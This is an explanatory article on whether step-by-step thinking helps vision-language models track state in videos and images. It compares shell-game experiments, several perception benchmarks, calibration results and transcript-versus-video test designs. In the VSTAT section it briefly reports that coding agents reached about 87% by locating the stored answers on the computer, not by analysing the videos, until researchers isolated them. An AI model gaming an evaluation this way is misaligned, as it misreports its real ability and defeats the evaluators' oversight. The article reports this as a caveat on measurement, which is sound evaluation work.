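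The architecture doesn't fix the limit at about ten swaps, either. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on twice as many picture games and nothing else. It then answered at least 90% correctly at up to 30 swaps, including games with five cups. It must have learned a more efficient method than the one found with the probes. Its accuracy fell to between 20% and 44% at 50 swaps, which was beyond its training range. A model's score when answering directly therefore depends on how it was trained and how long the game is, as well as how well it sees.

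### A ball that stays in the same layer

Ye and colleagues then changed the architecture so that the model could track the ball without passing its position up through the layers. An attention layer stores information about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. Normally, the layer computes this information from its input rather than its output, so only higher layers can use the output when the next swap arrives.

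In the modified model, RecurrentVLM, each attention layer replaces the stored information with a version computed from its own output. It does this after every group of two frames, which covers a quarter of a second of video. If $x_t$ is what the layer receives for group $t$ and $z_t$ is what it produces, then

$$z_t = f(x_t, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

The layer can now combine the latest frames with its own earlier results. In the shell game, the fourth layer reads the ball's last position from its earlier output, applies the current swap and stores the new position. The number of compositions can grow with the length of the video even though the number of layers is fixed.

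The researchers trained this version on the same games as the ordinary one, and it also answered with one token.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 40% | 41% | 32% |
| Trained | 100% | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| Trained, with recurrence | 100% | 100% | 91% | 99% |

RecurrentVLM still scored 84% on games with 100 swaps, more than three times as many as in the longest training game. Doubling the ordinary model's depth by running its layers twice didn't help on the long games.

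Probes could read the ball's position after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps. To check that the model used this information, Ye and colleagues copied the stored values from one game into another halfway through. The model's later answers followed the game the values came from in 98% of cases. Copying only the values from the latest two-frame group had the same effect in 83% of cases. The vectors in the attention layers therefore carried the state, as written positions do in a model that reasons in text.

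Like COCONUT, RecurrentVLM can do a long serial computation before giving a one-token answer, so its direct score means something different from an ordinary transformer's.

Recurrence also has drawbacks. RecurrentVLM took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to answer, depending on the video's length. When Ye and colleagues trained both versions on the Perception Test's general questions, the recurrent one scored 1.8 percentage points lower overall. It did better on several kinds of question about the state after an action but was 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events. The researchers think the model keeps the latest state but loses earlier details.

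## Visual benchmarks run at several thinking budgets

In the shell game, the last frame doesn't show which cup hides the ball, so a viewer has to track the cups through the earlier frames. Most visual benchmarks also contain questions that can be answered with one look at a picture. If written reasoning helps mainly by carrying state, thinking should raise scores on questions that combine several observations and make little difference on questions about what is currently visible.

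Four benchmarks tested models on the same pictures or videos with different amounts of thinking. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 51,060 questions about images, video and audio, such as whether a meme is hateful or whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. *OVO-S-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about the layout of places in first-person videos. *PerceptionComp* (2026) contains questions that require evidence from several parts of a video. *VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) consists of puzzles built from photographs.

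Some of the comparisons use different weights in the two conditions. Lin and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same 13 open-weight models, and *PerceptionComp* reports results for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at several budgets. In the other two studies, some comparisons use a single model, such as Qwen3.5 or GPT-5, and change its thinking switch or effort setting. Others use separate models, such as the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL.

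### One thought cut at six lengths

Lin and colleagues let each model write one piece of reasoning per question, up to 2,048 tokens. For smaller budgets, they cut the same reasoning after 0, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, added the marker that ends a thought, and read the probabilities the model gave to the answer labels. The models were not told about the limit. Every question gets an answer this way, so no reply counts as wrong just because it is unfinished.

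At the largest budget, thinking raised accuracy on images for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 9.2 percentage points and by 5.3 on average. On video, it raised accuracy for 12 of the 13, and the average change was 3.1 points. If a video always required combining more information than a picture, one would expect the larger gain on video.

But the number of frames is a poor guide to how much information a model must combine to answer a question. The charts, mathematics problems and chess positions in the image tasks can take several steps to work out from a single picture, while some of the video tasks only ask for the main action in a clip. The models also tended to write more about videos, and up to 39% of a model's thoughts on video reached the 2,048-token cap, so the cap may have hidden part of the benefit. It probably doesn't explain the one loss on video, because MiniCPM-o 4.5 fell from 60.0%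 to 58.3% while writing only about 330 tokens per question.

One of the video tasks is to count how many times a person repeats an action. This is close to pure state tracking, with the count so far as the state. The best accuracy among all the models rose only from 28.6% to 30.2% with thinking, even though written steps ought to help. A likely reason is that the models can't tell where one repetition ends and the next begins. Thinking was no more useful for predicting whether objects would touch or cars would collide. No model got more than 58% of these questions right at any budget, and guessing would get 50%.

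### Training that replaces the thinking

The benchmark also includes 12 models that answer without writing anything first. Lin and colleagues call them System-1 models, after the psychologists' term for fast, automatic judgement. They read the picture and the question and return a probability for each option in one forward pass. d3, the most accurate of them on images and video, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 13 models that can think.

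| Model and setting | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking off | 64.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking on | 70.6% | 67.0% |
| d3, one forward pass | 69.7% | 66.9% |

Training for quick decisions raised the direct score almost as much as thinking did. Qwen3.8-27B needed about 400 tokens per image question to score slightly higher than d3. On video, the best thinking model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, beat d3 by 1.8 points with about 1,200 tokens per question.

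So Qwen3.8-27B's architecture can score higher in one pass than the 64.8% the model scored without thinking, and the direct score depended on training, as it did in the shell game. The extra training may have improved d3's perception or taught the model how people usually label such questions, for example what counts as a foul. Many of the benchmark's sources are public, so some models may also have seen the material before.

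Thinking made a bigger difference in games, where a model chooses each move from screenshots and a short history. With thinking, all 13 models made more progress in a set of browser games, by 13 points on average. On BALROG, a collection of games that includes mazes and dungeon exploration, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 8% to 28%. These gains are consistent with the idea that thinking helps a model combine observations, but the visual input wasn't fixed, because a different move leads to a different next screen. Small improvements in each move can also add up over a game. Clef, another model trained from Qwen3.8-27B to decide in one pass, scored 33% on BALROG, so thinking was not the only way to improve the score.

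### Empty thoughts and very short ones

The model generates no reasoning with either a budget of zero or thinking off. The prompts for the two settings are identical for the Qwen3.5 models but differ slightly for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma. The thinking prompt for these last models contains either a line that sets the reasoning effort or a flag that indicates thinking is on. Lin and colleagues kept that prompt for a budget of zero and closed the thought immediately. These models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with a budget of zero than with thinking off.

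The images, weights and number of reasoning tokens were the same, so the loss must come from the prompt. Perhaps a model told to think relies on having done so when it answers. The loss is about as large as the average benefit of thinking on image tasks, so a study that used the empty thought as its baseline could report roughly twice the benefit for some of these models.

Very short thinking can be worse than none. DiffusionGemma, which writes by repeatedly refining a block of text, scored more than 13 points lower with 128 thinking tokens than with thinking off, on both images and video. The prompt can explain at most 6.4 of these points. Every question received an answer, so the rest must come from the unfinished reasoning. Skywork-R1V3's score also dropped at a small cap, but most likely because of replies that contained no answer.

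### Right more often, but too certain

Accuracy only records whether the option with the highest probability is correct. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, also takes into account how certain the model was. For one question, it is

$$\sum_o \big(p(o) - t(o)\big)^2,$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability the model gives to option $o$, and $t(o)$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

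On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 is off by 0.3 on each option, so its score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it gives 0.7 to the wrong option, its score is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. With a probability of 0.99, a correct answer scores almost zero, but a wrong one scores 1.96.

A model can therefore become more accurate and get a worse Brier score. Take an invented model that answers 65 of 100 such questions correctly, always with a probability of 0.7. Its average score is

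$$0.65 \times 0.18 + 0.35 \times 0.98 = 0.46.$$

If thinking raises it to 70 correct answers but makes it 99% certain every time, the average becomes 0.59, because the 30 remaining errors now count twice as much.

Something like this seems to have happened. Thinking made the Brier score worse for 10 of the 13 models on images and for 12 on video. The table shows four image results, with d3 for comparison.

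| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Brier score, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8% → 70.6% | 0.439 → 0.528 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64.5% → 68.5% | 0.461 → 0.545 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 59.3% → 60.3% | 0.563 → 0.710 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.5% → 68.4% | 0.629 → 0.591 |
| d3 (no thinking) | 69.7% | 0.377 |

A model that was completely certain of every answer would score 0 when right and 2 when wrong, so its Brier score would be twice its error rate. At Qwen3.8-27B's error rates, that would be about 0.70 with thinking off and 0.59 with thinking on. Its actual scores were 0.44 and 0.53, so thinking brought it much closer to complete certainty. The three models whose Brier scores improved on images, including both Gemma 4 models, were the closest to complete certainty with thinking off.

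This is probably because, once the reasoning has reached "B", the model only has to copy that letter and gives it nearly all the probability. Any uncertainty during the reasoning no longer shows in the answer probabilities. Lin and colleagues sampled only one thought per question. If they had sampled several and averaged the probabilities, differences between the thoughts' answers would probably have restored some of that uncertainty.

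### Things that have left the view

Li and colleagues' benchmark is the most direct test of the prediction because it sorts its 1,680 questions by what a model has to know when the question arrives. Each question comes during a first-person video, after 8.8 minutes on average, and the model receives 128 frames spread evenly over the video up to that point. The first group of questions is about the current view, such as how far away an object is. The second is about things that have left the view, such as whether the camera has been in this room before. The third asks the model to imagine a turn, a removed object or a route. The fourth is about the layout of the whole area, such as which rooms adjoin.

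The researchers compared nine pairs of models with and without thinking. The table gives the average change in accuracy for each kind of question and the median length of footage containing the necessary evidence. The last column covers only Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, because it has both modes in the same model.

| Question about | Footage needed | Change, all nine pairs | Pairs that improved | Change, Qwen3.5 only |
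|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current view | 2.0 s | −1.0 | 3 of 9 | −0.8 |
| Things out of view | 36.8 s | +3.9 | 8 of 9 | +6.7 |
| Imagined changes and routes | 2.0 s | −0.4 | 4 of 9 | −0.1 |
| A map of the area | 278.7 s | +2.2 | 5 of 9 | +7.2 |

The Qwen3.5 results fit the prediction well. Thinking helped when the evidence was spread over half a minute or more and made almost no difference when the evidence fitted into two seconds. The pattern is weaker across all nine pairs. On map questions, two of the Qwen3.5 models gained ten points each, and the other seven pairs averaged no change.

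The small loss on questions about the current view is less certain than the gain on questions about things out of view. Most of the loss comes from one model, InternVL-3.5-38B, which scored 7.7 points lower with thinking. Without that model, the average change is −0.2 points. With about 630 questions of this kind, a model's score can also vary by a couple of points through chance. Thinking evidently did little for current-view perception, but these results are weak evidence that it does harm.

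The results for questions about imagined changes are harder to explain. Mentally rotating a scene or planning a detour seems to require intermediate steps, yet thinking didn't help. These steps may be hard to write down, since describing how a whole room looks from the opposite corner takes far more words than noting that a ball is under the left cup.

*PerceptionComp* concentrates on questions that require combining evidence. One example asks which floor a person was on when they last appeared before dropping their apartment keys, as opposed to their office keys. To answer, a model has to tell the keys apart, find when the right ones were dropped, go back to the person's previous appearance and work out the floor. On 500 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate as its thinking budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, as the prediction implies. Without a run at zero tokens, though,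 this result doesn't show how much thinking adds to a direct answer.

In the benchmark's other comparison, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.2 points lower than the instruct version at 8 billion parameters, 1.3 higher at 30 billion and 4.2 higher at 235 billion. The two versions are separate models with different prompts, so the differences can't be attributed to thinking alone.

### Gains on a single picture

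*VisRes Bench* has three levels, and every question has four options. At the first level, the model picks the square missing from a photograph, or the picture that fits a scene when much of it is covered. At the second, it completes a three-by-three grid of photographs in which one attribute, such as the number of objects in each row, follows a rule. At the third, several attributes vary together. The table shows accuracy with less and more thinking, which means low and high effort for GPT-5 and thinking off and on for the other models.

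| Model | Missing pieces | One attribute | Several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% → 32.6% | 47.0% → 49.8% | 32.9% → 34.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9% → 29.2% | 26.7% → 39.2% | 25.2% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2% → 28.2% | 24.1% → 37.2% | 23.5% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.6% → 31.2% | 28.3% → 46.8% | 24.0% → 31.4% |

The gains in the middle column are large because the model can describe the photographs in words. Each grid has eight photographs and one missing, and once the model has written "two dogs, three dogs, four dogs" for part of the grid, the rule is obvious from the text.

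The other columns fit the prediction less well. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues describe the missing-piece questions as tests of perception, but the three open models gained five to eight points on them with thinking. Without thinking, all three scored at chance, so they went from no measurable ability to very little. The task arguably also involves combining, because the model has to compare the edges of the hole with four candidates. That reading would make the gains consistent with the prediction, but it also shows how easily one can redraw the line between recognising and combining after seeing the results.

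Thinking helped less on grids with several attributes, which require the most combining, than on grids with one, possibly because the models misread the photographs. Half of the subtasks with several attributes involve the direction an object faces. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about a single photograph from a grid, it got the colour right 97.6% of the time and the number of objects 94.2%, but the direction only 49.6%. With thinking on, it completed 96% of the grids in which each row had one colour, but only 22% of those in which each row had one direction. Combining observations in writing helps little when the observations are wrong, as with the misread swaps in the shell game.

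### Invented details, unfinished thoughts and habits from text

The prediction was that thinking would make little difference to simple perception, but some models did worse with it. A common explanation is that long reasoning introduces details that aren't in the picture. To check for this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the errors in the reasoning behind wrong answers. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, 60% to 80% of the wrong answers came from reasoning that described a spatial relation the frames didn't show or relied on general expectations, such as where kitchens usually are, without citing anything visible.

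The labels are fairly trustworthy. Two researchers classified 120 cases by hand and agreed on 103, and GPT-5.4 gave the same label for 84 of those 103. But GPT-5.4 saw only four to six frames from the relevant part of each video, while the models had seen 128, so some details that looked invented may have been visible in frames GPT-5.4 didn't see.

A bigger problem is that the researchers examined only wrong answers that came with reasoning. A model that misperceives a room will give the same wrong answer with or without thinking, and any reasoning it writes will contain the mistake. Showing that the reasoning caused the error would require a comparison with the same questions with thinking off. The conclusion that ungrounded reasoning amplifies spatial errors therefore goes further than this evidence. The extra swaps that Gemini 3 models described in the shell game are a better example of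 this effect, because the same models could correctly name the ball's starting position when asked directly.

An early misreading can also spread through later steps. *PerceptionComp* found that in failed answers from Gemini 3 models, the first error came at step one in only 5% of cases and at step three in 40%. The models usually began with correct observations, then settled on an object that matched part of the description but was in the wrong place, and based the rest of their reasoning on it.

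Unfinished thoughts explain some of the losses. In the first-person videos, 591 of Qwen3.5's thoughts ran past a limit of 32,000 tokens without an answer, and the researchers counted them as wrong. If all three sizes answered every question, that is about one reply in nine. Guessing on those questions would have raised the three models' average score by three to four points, which is more than the average loss on the current view. In the photograph puzzles, Malagurski Törtei and colleagues also marked replies that looped or ran out of space as wrong. Both studies may therefore underestimate what thinking can do.

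Another explanation is that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics, code and other text, and treat pictures like word problems. Reasoning that never mentions anything visible would fit this explanation, as would the large gains on rule-based grids, which resemble puzzles that are often given to models as text. The gains on questions about places no longer in the camera's view fit it less well, since few text problems are like that. Testing this would require training one version of a model to reason about text and another to reason about pictures, which none of the four studies did.

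### Frames and pixels

Several of these benchmarks also varied what the models could see, which often affected perception more than thinking did. Li and colleagues found that four large models scored 5 to 8 points higher on questions about the current view when given only the last frame instead of 128 frames from the whole video. The earlier frames evidently made it harder for the models to use the last one. On questions about things that had left the view, the models scored 15 to 21 points lower with only the last frame.

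More visual detail can also improve accuracy. In a separate test by Malagurski Törtei and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy on missing pieces rose from 45% to 57% when the images went from 512 to 2,048 pixels a side. Raising the effort from low to high had added about one point. On *PerceptionComp*, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 27.0% to 34.8% when it received 64 frames instead of 16. Lin and colleagues hid a short clip in a long video and asked whether and where it appeared. A model was right 94% of the time with one frame per second, but only 60% to 85% of the time with 16 to 64 frames in total.

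A score at low effort therefore depends on choices about frames and resolution that are unrelated to the model's weights. Even for people, a single viewing is a poor test of eyesight when a question combines many details. Participants who could watch the videos in *PerceptionComp* only once got 19% right, about the same as guessing among five options, while experts who could rewatch them freely got every question right.

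## Replacing the picture with text to separate perception from tracking

In a three-cup game with thinking off, a model will be right about a third of the time whether it can't make out any of the swaps or identifies every swap but can't combine them.

Scores above chance are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a model reads all the swaps in a game correctly with probability $p$ and, when it has, combines them correctly with probability $c$. If it guesses in all other games, its accuracy is

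$$pc + \frac{1 - pc}{3}.$$

A score of 60% implies that $pc$ is 0.4. The model might have perfect perception and combine the swaps correctly 40% of the time, or the reverse, so a low direct score doesn't show which ability is missing. A score of 98% implies that $pc$ is 0.97. Neither probability can then be lower than 0.97, so a high direct score is good evidence of perception.

### Four scores instead of one

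A transcript can help to separate perception from tracking. It replaces the video with a text list of the events, such as "the left and middle cups change places", so the model has nothing to perceive. Testing the same model on the video and on the transcript, each with thinking off and on, gives four scores. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the model can and can't do | Video, direct | Video, thinking | Transcript, direct | Transcript, thinking |
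|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the swaps but can't combine them without writing | 33% | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| Can't read the swaps but combines them easily | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Can't read the swaps, and can't combine them without writing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Can do either alone, but not both before its first word | 33% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Can't combine swaps even in writing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

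The direct score on video is the same in every row. The direct score on the transcript shows whether the model can combine swaps without writing out intermediate steps, and the video score with thinking shows whether it can see the swaps when it is allowed to reason first. The four scores in the last row can't be used to judge perception, because a model that can't combine swaps would fail however well it saw them.

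Results that match the fourth row would still not show whether thinking helped the model read the swaps or only combine them. GPT-6 Sol's video scores don't show this either.

The transcript also has to leave out the ball's position after each swap, because otherwise the model only needs to read the last line.

### Thinking levels on VSTAT

Yu and colleagues ran part of this design on their benchmark, VSTAT, which has 834 clips and 1,500 questions. The clips include 450 computer animations, 304 YouTube videos and 80 of the researchers' own recordings. The questions ask, for example, which word someone types on a keyboard, or where one small piece of a Rubik's cube ends up. No single frame contains the answer. Numerical answers can earn partial credit, so counting seven page turns instead of eight earns 80% of a point.

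People, including some of the paper's authors, scored 90.5%. They could watch each clip several times, and nobody answered questions they had helped to write. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 37.8%.

| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → high | 44.4% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low → high | 39.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, off → on | 33.2% | 28.2% |
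| InternVL3.5-8B, off → on | 30.6% | 30.2% |

Yu and colleagues say that more thinking hurts performance, but three of the four changes are one point or less, which chance could easily produce. The fourth, a five-point drop for Qwen3-VL-8B, comes from comparing separate instruct and thinking models, which apparently also received different numbers of frames. Both models scored below the 37.8% baseline, so they showed little ability that thinking could improve or damage.

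Gemini 3.1 Pro's average stayed flat with more thinking, but its score rose from 38.5% to 41.6% on the animations and fell from 54.1% to 49.9% on the researchers' own recordings. Neither setting turned thinking off, so the Gemini results don't include direct answers.

The paper gives examples in which more thinking led to a worse answer, though they don't show how often this happens. In one clip, a barista fills four cups with espresso. At the low thinking level, Gemini 3 Flash counted four. At the high level, it counted two cups being filled and four more standing on top of the machine, and answered six.

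### Three tasks in words

For three of the animated tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced the video with a transcript. One task is a shell game, and another asks where a ball ends up in a tilting box. The third asks how many times a particular face of a coloured die lands on the bottom as the die rolls across a surface. The transcript gives the direction of each roll and the colours of the three visible faces after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out from the first roll that pink was opposite red, then counted the times red was on top.

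Models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro solved these tasks perfectly from the transcripts. On video, they did considerably worse even with five-second clips, and no better than guessing with clips longer than ten seconds. Since the models could combine the events when they read them as text, Yu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is perception.

That conclusion applies to models with thinking on. The paper reports no transcript results with thinking off, and every reply it prints includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. Without thinking, the same model might fail on the transcripts too. The experiment therefore doesn't show why a model scores low on video when it answers directly.

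In the control for missed frames, slowing the videos down barely raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy. This makes missed frames a less likely explanation for its errors but doesn't rule them out for the fastest events. Gemini samples one frame per second, and the slowing stretches the shortest events only from 0.2 seconds to one second. A one-second swap may still get just one frame, below Liu and Lee's minimum of two.

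The finding that most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures came from misrecognised events has the same limit. It rests on 70 questions for which the model could write down each state. Doing so would have prevented many composition errors, so the proportions could be quite different with thinking off. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a written trace is only indirect evidence of what a model saw.

Transcripts are practical only for simple tasks. The researchers had to supply them by hand because the models couldn't reliably describe even these animations, and they note that an adequate description of a real video could take longer to read than the video takes to watch. A transcriber also does part of the task. To list every shot in a basketball clip, for example, the transcriber has to decide what counts as a shot and who took it.

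Giving models much more computation didn't help either. On 39 questions where guessing the most common answers would score 50.8%, two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 53.4% and 37.6%. The agents could write programs to analyse the video and took about half an hour per question. Before the researchers isolated them from other files, coding agents scored about 87% by finding the answers on the computer instead of reasoning about the video.

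### The same swaps as text and as pictures

*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2026) reports all four scores for a version of the shell game with still pictures. Models received ten swaps, either in words such as "1 swap 3" or as pictures with the two shells' numbers highlighted in green. The starting position was always in text. The prompt for direct answers allowed only the number of the final shell, while the prompt for written steps told the same models to think step by step.

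| Model | Pictures, direct | Pictures, written steps | Text, direct | Text, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 77% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 72% | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 37% | 33% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 35% | 31% | 77% |

All nine models that answered directly scored close to chance in both formats. They couldn't combine ten swaps before their first word even when the text named each swap, so their direct scores on pictures don't show how well they saw the pictures. GPT-4o's result also strengthens the suspicion that it wrote out steps in LinearWorld, though the questions in the two tasks differ.

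Cohen and Mooney tested perception separately by showing a model one picture and asking which shells were being swapped. All six models they tested, including GPT-4o, were right every time. GPT-4o can therefore recognise every swap but still scores only 32% when it answers directly, so it would be badly wrong to treat that score as a measure of its perception.

The chess version gives each move either as text, such as "e2e4", or as an arrow on a picture of a board. After ten moves, the model has to give the whole position. Answering directly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the position exactly right in 19% of text games and none of the picture games. With written steps, it got 81% and 30%. Perception matters more here, because some models misread the arrows. GPT-4o named 92.9% of single moves correctly, and if its errors were independent, it would read all ten moves correctly in only

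$$0.929^{10} \approx 48\%$$

of games.

Stronger models have since closed the gap on short shell games. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the ten-swap games from pictures, and GPT-5.2 solved 99%.

### Perception or visual reasoning

Cohen and Mooney reach the opposite conclusion from Yu and colleagues. They attribute the gap between text and pictures mainly to "visual reasoning" rather than perception. Their main evidence is a two-step test in which the model translates each picture into words and then tracks the shells from its own text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 98%, the same as its accuracy with the original text.

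Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests' visual material. Models can perceive a green highlight on a still picture but often misperceive a swap between identical moving cups, so both conclusions can be right about their own tests.

The two-step test also changes how the pictures are presented. The model names each swap from a separate picture, but the ordinary test shows all ten pictures at once. There, the model might misread the sixth picture because the other nine interfere, which would be a perception error. Checking for this would require showing the model all ten pictures together and asking it to list the swaps without tracking the ball.

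*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar experiment on abstract puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. Models did significantly better when a first stage turned the images into written descriptions and a second stage solved the puzzle from those descriptions. The paper calls this a perception bottleneck and traces about 80% of failures to misidentified objects. But if describing an image first raises the score, the model can evidently extract more from the image than it uses when it solves the puzzle in one stage. Whether that is a failure of perception or of reasoning depends partly on how the terms are defined.

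Malagurski Törtei and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by writing the descriptions of their photograph grids themselves, for example "3 blue globes". GPT-5 solved 85% of the one-attribute grids from these descriptions, compared with 50% from the photographs. For grids with several attributes, it solved 66% from the descriptions and 34% from the photographs. Perception accounts for much of the difference, but GPT-5 still failed about a third of the harder grids when they were given as text. The paper reports no text results for GPT-5 with thinking limited.

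Success on a transcript may also be weaker evidence about video than it seems. Cohen and Mooney used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on the shell game. Training on text raised its accuracy on text from 38% to 92%, but its accuracy on pictures stayed near chance. Training on pictures raised its accuracy on pictures to 90% but left its accuracy on text at 39%. In this model, the tracking skill learned from one kind of input did not transfer to the other. A model that combines swaps perfectly from a transcript might therefore still fail to combine swaps it has seen in a video.

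### Pictures that shorten the reasoning

Replacing text with a picture can itself make a model write less. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images of that text. With images, most models skipped the step-by-step working and wrote replies 8.6 to 85 times shorter. The table shows how this affected Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

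| How the model received the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text | 93.6% |
| Image | 30.7% |
| Image, with instructions to copy out the text and then solve it in one reply | 56.9% |
| Image, copied out in one call and solved from the copy in another | 94.8% |

The last row shows that the model could read the images almost perfectly. It scored low on them because it didn't work through the problem, although nobody had limited its thinking. When Sun and colleagues trained models on the reasoning those models had produced for the text versions, paired with the images, their accuracy on images rose until it matched or exceeded their accuracy on text.

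*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that all its models did worse on images than on text, even though they could recover the content of the problems from the images.

The effect isn't universal, and copying can lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 96% on GSM8K whether the problems were given as text or as images, but only 68% when it solved them from its own copy. Changing the font also moved accuracy by up to 38 points.

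In the crossed design, "thinking on" may therefore not be the same condition for a video and its transcript. A model that writes 600 tokens about the transcript and 20 about the video has had much less opportunity to track anything in the video. The token count has to be reported with each of the four scores, or a difference in reasoning will look like a difference in perception.

### When a direct answer does measure perception

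Limiting thinking can isolate perception if the question requires only one observation. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested this with thinking off, using simple drawings and four small models, two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4.

| Question | Direct accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the outlined shape? | 98–100% | 25% |
| Where is one shape relative to another? | 90–100% | 25% |
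| Which side has more dots? | 72–87% | 50% |
| What is the whole shape behind the cover? | 73–81% | 25% |
| Which side has more red circles, with some shapes partly hidden? | 52–67% | 50% |

The first four questions each test a single judgement, and the last combines them. To answer it, a model has to recognise each shape, match it with its colour, assign it to a side and compare the totals. On average, the models got 58.6% of these questions right with thinking off and 75.5% with thinking on. Qwen3.5-9B improved most, from 66.5% to 94.0%. The larger Gemma model fell slightly, from 57.5% to 54.5%, but it ran out of tokens on 42% of the questions.

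Errors in perception, as well as difficulty combining information, contribute to the low direct scores on the combined question. The models misjudged about a quarter of the partly hidden shapes when shown them one at a time, and a few such errors in one drawing could change which side appeared to have more circles. But Qwen3.5-9B reached 94% with thinking, so it must have been able to extract most of the necessary information from the drawings.

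A direct score is therefore a reasonable measure of perception when the question asks for one thing visible at one moment and the answer needs no further steps. A question about the colour of an outlined shape meets this condition, as does the single-picture test in MET-Bench. The tester also has to control the answer format, and even then the score applies only to the resolution and prompt used.

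Comparing two groups of dots is a borderline case. People can do it at a glance, but it requires estimating two quantities and comparing them, and a model might fail at any of these steps. When a question depends on several events, as in the shell game and nearly all of VSTAT, a low direct score doesn't measure perception alone.

### The missing scores

The table shows how much of the crossed design the main studies cover. A dash means that the study reports no such result.

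| Study and model | Visual, direct | Visual, thinking | Text, direct | Text, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol, cup videos | 30% | 84% | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, animations over ten seconds | – | About chance | – | 100% |
| Cohen and Mooney, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still pictures | 38% | 77% | 35% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, average of four models, combined question | 58.6% | 75.5% | – | – |

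No published study appears to have filled all four cells for moving video. Every video study here lacks the direct score on a transcript, which is needed to tell how much of a low direct score comes from composition. Testers can't get either direct score for models that always think, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap would be easy to close for GPT-6 Sol. The model can answer directly, its two video scores already exist, and the program that generates the cup videos controls every swap. A tester would only need to write those swaps out as text and run the model on them with thinking off and then on.

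## Reading published scores obtained at different effort levels

Most people see a model's score in a developer's report or on a leaderboard, often as a single number. Changing the effort level can change that score by three points or by more than sixty, depending on the test.

### One model, several scores

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for two DeepSeek models at three settings: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. Between no thinking and maximum effort, the smaller model, V4-Flash, improved its score from 83.0% to 86.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its score rose from 71.2% to 88.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and from 40.8% to 94.8% on problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

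For mathematics, DeepSeek prompted the models to reason step by step even with thinking off, so 40.8% isn't a score for direct answers. The context window, which has to hold both the question and the reply, also grew with effort, from about 8,000 tokens with thinking off to 128,000 at high effort and 384,000 at maximum. Some of the low scores may come from replies that ran out of room.

On SWE Verified, where a model repairs real software by issuing commands, V4-Flash gained only about five points. The commands and their results stay in the model's context, so even with thinking off, the model has a written record of the state and many forward passes. This may be why thinking adds less there.

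DeepSeek's next model has a finer control, an effort value from 1 to 100 set in the system prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that raising this value from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and made the output about 2.5 times as long. Values between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of the top setting with less than half the tokens. DeepSeek's public service offers three preset levels, and its "low" level is 50.

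The company Artificial Analysis tests models independently and combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for one OpenAI model:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Time per task | Wait before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 min | 3 s |
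| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 min | 6 s |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 min | 37 s |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 min | 97 s |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 min | 200 s |

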